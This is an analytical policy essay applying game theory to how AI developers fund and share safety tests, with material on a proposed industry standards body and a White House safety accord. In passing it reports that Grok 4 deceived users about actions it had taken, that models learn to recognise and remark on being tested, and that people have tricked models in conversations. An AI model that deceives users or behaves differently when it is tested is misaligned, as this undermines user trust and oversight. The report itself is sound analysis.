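Cross-testing also carries a legal risk. If a rival documents a danger and the developer releases the model anyway, the warning could be used against the developer in court. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said the liability "would be enormous". Ehsan argues that a voluntary arrangement is unlikely to last, because revealing a model's weak points hurts the developer's business immediately while the safety benefit is spread widely. That is a plausible explanation for the failed agreement, but no one involved has publicly confirmed it.

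Developers that withhold their tests from one another waste money on duplicates. Suppose each of the five developers builds the $20 million test and keeps it private. All five are protected, but they spend $100 million in total when one shared $20 million test would have been enough. Their total payoff is $400 million, the same as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, where each may wait for another to pay and sometimes nobody builds the test. An outsider who saw no published test might wrongly conclude that nobody had paid for one.

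Companies share more readily when each gets something directly in return. Since 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have exchanged information about Chinese competitors' attempts to copy their models (Bloomberg, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, 2026). A warning about a copier protects the recipient's revenue, and the recipient may later have a warning to offer in return. The 2025 swap also gave each side something in return. A developer that releases a tool like Petri has no guarantee of getting anything back.

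### Whether one payer is enough

In the volunteer's dilemma, a second payment adds nothing. That is roughly true of software, since nobody needs two identical copies of Petri, but less true of tests. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic has said no single team can explore all the useful ideas for evaluations. Anthropic invites outsiders to contribute scenarios to Petri, and OpenAI learned something from Anthropic's tests on unfamiliar subjects, such as whistleblowing.

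Suppose a test has a 60% chance of catching a hidden fault that would cost each of five developers $100 million. The first test is worth $60 million to each developer. A second test with independent blind spots catches 60% of what the first one missed, so it is worth another $24 million to each. A third is worth $9.6 million to each. If each test costs $20 million, exactly two developers pay in any equilibrium where no developer randomizes. The group would do best with three tests, because the third is worth $48 million to all five together. Developers still free ride, but some tests that look like duplicates are worth paying for. If the second test has the same blind spots as the first, the money spent on it is wasted and the original game applies.

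Tests also don't transfer perfectly between models. One of OpenAI's tests of Claude replayed conversations in which people had tricked particular OpenAI models. Claude did very well, as OpenAI expected, but it may have weaknesses that those conversations didn't test. Anthropic explains that Dish, an add-on to Petri, is meant to make tests more realistic by running them with a model's real system prompt (its standing instructions) and the software around it. Only the developer has all of this before release, so it has to do part of the work itself.

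This adaptation reduces what a free tool is worth. If each developer must spend $50 million to adapt and run a test that would save it $100 million, the tool is worth only $50 million to each. The builder's cost ratio then rises from 0.2 to 20/50, or 0.4. The table shows the effect on five developers, with λ = 5 per $100 million in the QRE columns.

| Each user's cost of adapting the test | Cost ratio (r) | Nash: chance that each builds it | Nash: chance that nobody does | QRE: chance that each builds it | QRE: chance that nobody does |
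|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.20 | 33% | 13% | 41% | 7% |
| $50 million | 0.40 | 20% | 32% | 36% | 11% |
| $70 million | 0.67 | 10% | 60% | 33% | 13% |
| $80 million | 1.00 | 0% | 100% | 31% | 15% |

Under Nash play, no developer builds a tool that is expensive to adapt. The QRE figures change much less, because a mistaken payment costs at most $20 million, and at this λ developers often make mistakes of that size. Anything that makes tools easier to adapt, such as the shared testing software and standards that OpenAI called for after the swap, therefore makes it more likely that somebody will build the next tool.

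Maintaining a shared test also costs money. All three of the strongest models in OpenAI's password test scored 100%, so the test can no longer distinguish between them. Models also learn to recognise tests. The changes in Petri 2.0 cut the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested by a median of 47%, which leaves about half of the problem. If a test is useful for only a year or two, the same developer or a new one has to pay again.

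If one developer's careless release can harm all the others, the greatest difficulty is getting developers to use the test. Suppose the $100 million that each developer stands to lose comes in equal parts from faults in the five companies' models. A developer that runs the test on its own model saves itself $20 million and the other four a total of $80 million. If running the test costs $10 million, everyone does so. If it costs $30 million, the decision to run it is a prisoner's dilemma in which nobody does, although each use would leave the group $70 million better off. The free test then protects no one, and no developer has a reason to build it.

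Outsiders can partly make up for a developer that doesn't run the test. Anthropic's January 2026 results included xAI's model Grok 4, which stood out for deceiving users about actions it had taken. xAI did not have to adopt Petri for this to become public. But Grok 4 was already on sale by then, and outsiders can't test a model this way until its developer gives them access.

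## An industry standards body and the White House accord

No outsider can make a developer run a free test or open a model to testing before release. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed addressing both problems with a new standards body that would test the most capable models before release. Under his proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the industry would probably provide most of the body's funding.

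### A self-regulator for frontier AI

Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private non-profit that works under the Securities and Exchange Commission and charges its members fees, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

The new body would classify any model that scored high enough on its chosen benchmarks as a frontier model. Developers would share these models with the body up to 30 days before release so that it could test them for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. Sharing would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*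 (2026) leads with the proposal that the body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if dangers grew.

The body would write its first tests with the developers' help. Later it would build its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass. Rivals can't run a secret test themselves, the way they can run Petri, but they all benefit if it keeps a dangerous model off the market. The proposal does less for other shared safety research, because Hassabis wanted the body only to encourage developers to fund safety research properly.

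*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among the other executives who endorsed the idea, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. The White House was already considering a similar idea that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

The government's version then stalled. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

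Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and specify how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made.

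In September, the working group had still not settled the membership rules. It also had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or how it would divide that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that already tests some models. 李 reports that the first round of evaluations would probably not cover Meta and many open-source developers, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, but the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

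Public accounts do not identify who would pay. Members' dues are the obvious guess, given the FINRA model. The authority's enforcement powers were also unclear, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). As of early December 2026, the three companies do not appear to have launched the authority.

### Dues, rotas and fines

Suppose five developers would each gain $100 million from a test that costs $40 million. In units of $100 million, B = 1 and c = 0.4. If all five belong to a body that splits the cost equally, the test certainly exists, and each developer pays 0.08 and nets 0.92. Without the body, each can expect only 0.6 in the mixed Nash equilibrium, or about 0.72 under QRE with λ = 5. Every developer therefore gains from the body, although each would gain slightly more if the other four paid for everything.

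The developers could sign a contract under which nobody pays unless all five sign. A perfect responder then never does worse by signing. If another developer refuses, the contract lapses and all five play the original game. If the other four sign, signing raises the developer's payoff from 0.6 to 0.92.

Noise makes such a contract fragile. With λ = 5, each developer signs only about 52% of the time, because its signature probably won't matter, and all five sign less than 4% of the time. With λ = 20, all five sign 98% of the time. Greater precision made it more likely in the original game that nobody would pay, but it helps here because no developer can rely on the others to sign in its place. Real companies can negotiate and try again after a refusal, so 4% understates their chances. The result still suggests that one hesitant developer could hold up a body that requires everyone to join,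 which may be why the three companies are not waiting for Meta.

A rota avoids the need to collect money. If the industry needs five such tests, each developer builds one, and its average cost per test is again 0.08. If nobody steps in for a developer that refuses its turn, that developer goes without the test too, so the rota can enforce itself. But like any informal understanding about who pays, it breaks down when responses are imprecise, as they are at λ = 5. The developer with the last turn can also use four tests before paying for any, and may then leave.

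If costs differ, permanently naming the developer with the lowest costs as the payer would save money, but that developer would want compensation. The sensible arrangement is to combine a named payer with dues, so that this developer builds the test and the others reimburse it for their shares.

If each developer that doesn't pay for the test owes a fine f, the net cost of paying is only c − f. A fine of 0.32 lowers the net cost from 0.4 to 0.08, and the Nash rate of payment rises from 20% to 47%, which is the best common rate. The chance that nobody pays drops from 32% to 4%. With a fine above 0.4, all five developers would build the same test, and their total payoff would be 3.0, no better than in the mixed equilibrium without fines. Fines work much better for collecting dues, because a developer that owes 0.08 will pay if the fine is slightly higher.

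### Joining as a volunteer's dilemma

All this assumes the five developers belong to the body. If outsiders benefit from its tests too, each developer may prefer to stay out and let the others join.

Suppose that any developer may join, that those who join split the cost of 0.4 equally, and that all five benefit if at least one joins. A second member would pay 0.2 for a test that would exist anyway, so in every equilibrium without randomizing, exactly one developer joins and pays the full cost. In the mixed equilibrium, each developer joins with probability 32%, and nobody joins 14.5% of the time. Failure is less likely than in the original game because a developer that joins may share the cost with others, but each developer still has a reason to wait for another to join.

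The table compares the arrangements for five developers, with λ = 5 in the QRE columns. Fines count as transfers rather than losses in the totals.

| Arrangement | Nash: chance of no test | QRE: chance of no test | Nash: total payoff | QRE: total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 16.3% | 3.00 | 3.58 |
| Fine of 0.32 for not paying | 4.3% | 3.6% | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| Voluntary membership, members split the cost | 14.5% | 6.6% | 3.93 | 4.30 |
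| Dues that bind all five | 0% | 0% | 4.60 | 4.60 |

Voluntary membership fails more often than the fine but gives a higher total, because the members never build the same test twice.

A minimum size also helps. If the body starts only when three developers have joined, and nobody pays otherwise, exactly three joining is an equilibrium. Each member pays about 0.13 and keeps 0.87, while the two outsiders keep the full 1. The Standards Authority, with its three founders, could end up like this, although Meta's expected absence from the first round seems to have more to do with how the founders define a frontier model than with free riding.

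Limiting the tests to members, the usual cure for free riding, would be self-defeating here because an outsider without them may release a model that harms everyone. The body could instead offer members a separate benefit, such as a certificate that customers value. A certificate worth more than 0.08 to each developer would keep all five in once they had joined, whereas a lone developer would need a private return of 0.4 to cover its whole cost. But if the certificate is worth less than 0.2, the body can still get stuck with one member, because the second to join would pay 0.2. Hassabis expected the title of "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige, which might be worth that much to a small company but probably not to Google.

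Under his mandatory stage, no developer would stay out to save $8 million, because it would have to pass the body's tests to sell in the United States. Foreign developers that wanted American customers would also have to take part.

### Government matching

Governments can also make contributing cheaper by adding to what developers give. The most specific proposal is in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, by Cristian Trout. Developers would have to pay the government a fee for each large training run, which would rise with the risk that experts assigned to it. Part of the revenue would top up developers' contributions to safety research. (The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whose work the paper discusses, had suggested punitive damages for harms linked to uninsurable risks, which is a different idea.)

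The top-up would follow a formula called quadratic financing. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If five developers give $1.6 million each, the square roots add up to about 6.3, so the project receives $40 million, of which the government pays $32 million. But if one developer gives $40 million alone, the government adds nothing.

Matching by this formula therefore does little for a lone volunteer. A developer that expects the others to give nothing still faces the full cost of the test, and the others can still wait for it to pay. The formula works better for a fund where contributions add up. In the earlier example, four developers stop giving when their fund holds $10 million, although $40 million would be best for them as a group. With quadratic matching, an extra dollar from one of them brings about four dollars into the fund. Each gives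 $2.5 million, the government adds $30 million, and the fund reaches $40 million.

If the same four developers paid for the top-up through equal compulsory fees, each would spend $10 million in total, a quarter of the fund. The matching would determine which projects got the money, but the fees would raise most of it.

Another advantage of the proposal is that a developer whose research reduces its risk also pays a lower fee. But developers could cheat the formula. One that secretly split its gift among four apparent donors would quadruple what the project received. The paper calls for defences against this and against donors who agree to fund each other's projects, and it acknowledges that the formula needs more testing.

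### What the White House accord changes

On 29 September 2026, five days after the report about the Standards Authority, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, a founder of the AI Safety Fund, was not a signatory.

Each company agreed to put in place four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned;
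- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of its board that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though its text acknowledges that laws might later require the same steps. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one term as "police yourselves". Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

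Zuckerberg and Huang both signed, although they had opposed the public-private regulator. That would make sense if they expected the accord to cost their companies little. None of its four layers requires anyone to pay for research that a rival could use, and only the regular meetings might produce something the companies share.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer can still choose its speed and still gains by going faster. Even if audits doubled every developer's safety share from 5% to 10% of computing power, the risk of catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75% to 67.5%, partly because the share for capability research would rise from 50% to 59%. Turning the four layers into law would not change this result.

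The argument is convincing about incentives, but the model leaves out one way audits could slow development. An auditor might find a fault that persuades the board to postpone a release. Gan accepts that the model cannot measure how well the controls work. It is uncertain whether boards would act on bad results, especially because the accord does not require companies to publish them.

Gan finds one alternative to a common speed limit, which is for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately. In the model, no developer could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. This is more a theoretical benchmark than a policy, because real open-source releases come late and leave much out, and foreign rivals can read them too.

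An audit law, such as the one Illinois passed in 2026, goes further than the accord by requiring large developers to have independent audits, presumably at their own expense. Such a law is suited to getting every developer to use a test. In the earlier example, no developer runs the test, even though the test itself is free, because running it costs a developer $30 million and saves it only $20 million. If a law makes all five run it, each pays $30 million and avoids $100 million in losses.

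But an audit law doesn't determine who develops the test. Five developers with five auditors might pay for much the same test five times. If they all hire the same auditor, that auditor can spread the cost over its fees, which would then work like dues. A standards body and an audit law are more useful together, since the body can build a test once and the law can require everyone to use it.

### Self-regulation without enforcement

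Most critics of the FINRA model doubt that a body will be strict with the companies that fund it. Kahn describes complaints that FINRA protects brokers more than investors. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it applied the label to none, although a consulting firm that advises securities litigators counted at least 13 that seemed to deserve it.

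In the audit example, running the test leaves a developer $10 million worse off, so a perfect responder complies once the expected fine exceeds $10 million. If the body catches only one offender in four, the fine itself must exceed $40 million. With noisy developers at λ = 5 per $100 million, an expected fine of just over $10 million gets only about half of them to comply, and 90% compliance takes an expected fine of about $54 million. A body that depends on its members' goodwill would find it hard to impose fines this large, and the accord imposes no fines at all.

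Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted a precise plan for making them mandatory. Hassabis answers that the body should first show that its tests work. This is reasonable, because nobody yet knows how to measure frontier models reliably. But his proposal sets no date for making the rules mandatory, and the companies' own version has no regulator with the power to do so.

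Dividing the costs differently might reduce the conflict of interest. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare a developer-funded body to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They propose that only neutral money fund decisions about what counts as safe. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. Developers would also commit money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

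The proposal fits the volunteer's dilemma well. The testing tools are the part that one payment can supply to everybody, and developers can share their cost without writing their own rules. The multi-year commitment would stop a developer from leaving after others had paid. The weak point is the neutral money, which a government or foundation would have to volunteer.

### Smaller developers and antitrust

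Rules that large developers write for themselves may also keep out competitors. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, as calling the plan "a cartel by another name". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together are asking for protection from challengers.

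Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier and put open-source representatives on the board. The exemption would protect most start-ups, but not one about to catch up, and the body itself would choose the benchmarks that determine who is exempt. Equal dues could also be a problem, because a developer that would gain only $5 million from the test should not have to pay $8 million for it. Dues proportional to revenue would be fairer and would still cover the cost.

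Hassabis expects developers to help fix serious faults that appear after release, but developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can't recall the copies people already have. The review before release would therefore matter more for these models, and a strict body might hold them to a higher standard than closed models.

The antitrust risk depends on what the developers agree to do. Some legal experts think a coordinated pause could count as an illegal restriction of output. Amodei has asked the government to mediate between the companies or grant waivers. In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to exempt some safety cooperation. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, doesn't expect to need a waiver, because airlines already share safety information under existing law.

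Lehane's comparison is more persuasive for shared tests than for a slowdown. According to Gan, the Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and standards work under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against any harm to competition. Five companies that split the cost of a safety test and publish it would have a good case, since the test doesn't reduce what they sell or raise its price. A rota would probably need more care, because it divides work among competitors. Without a waiver, the companies would find it much harder to give their standards body the power to slow everyone down.
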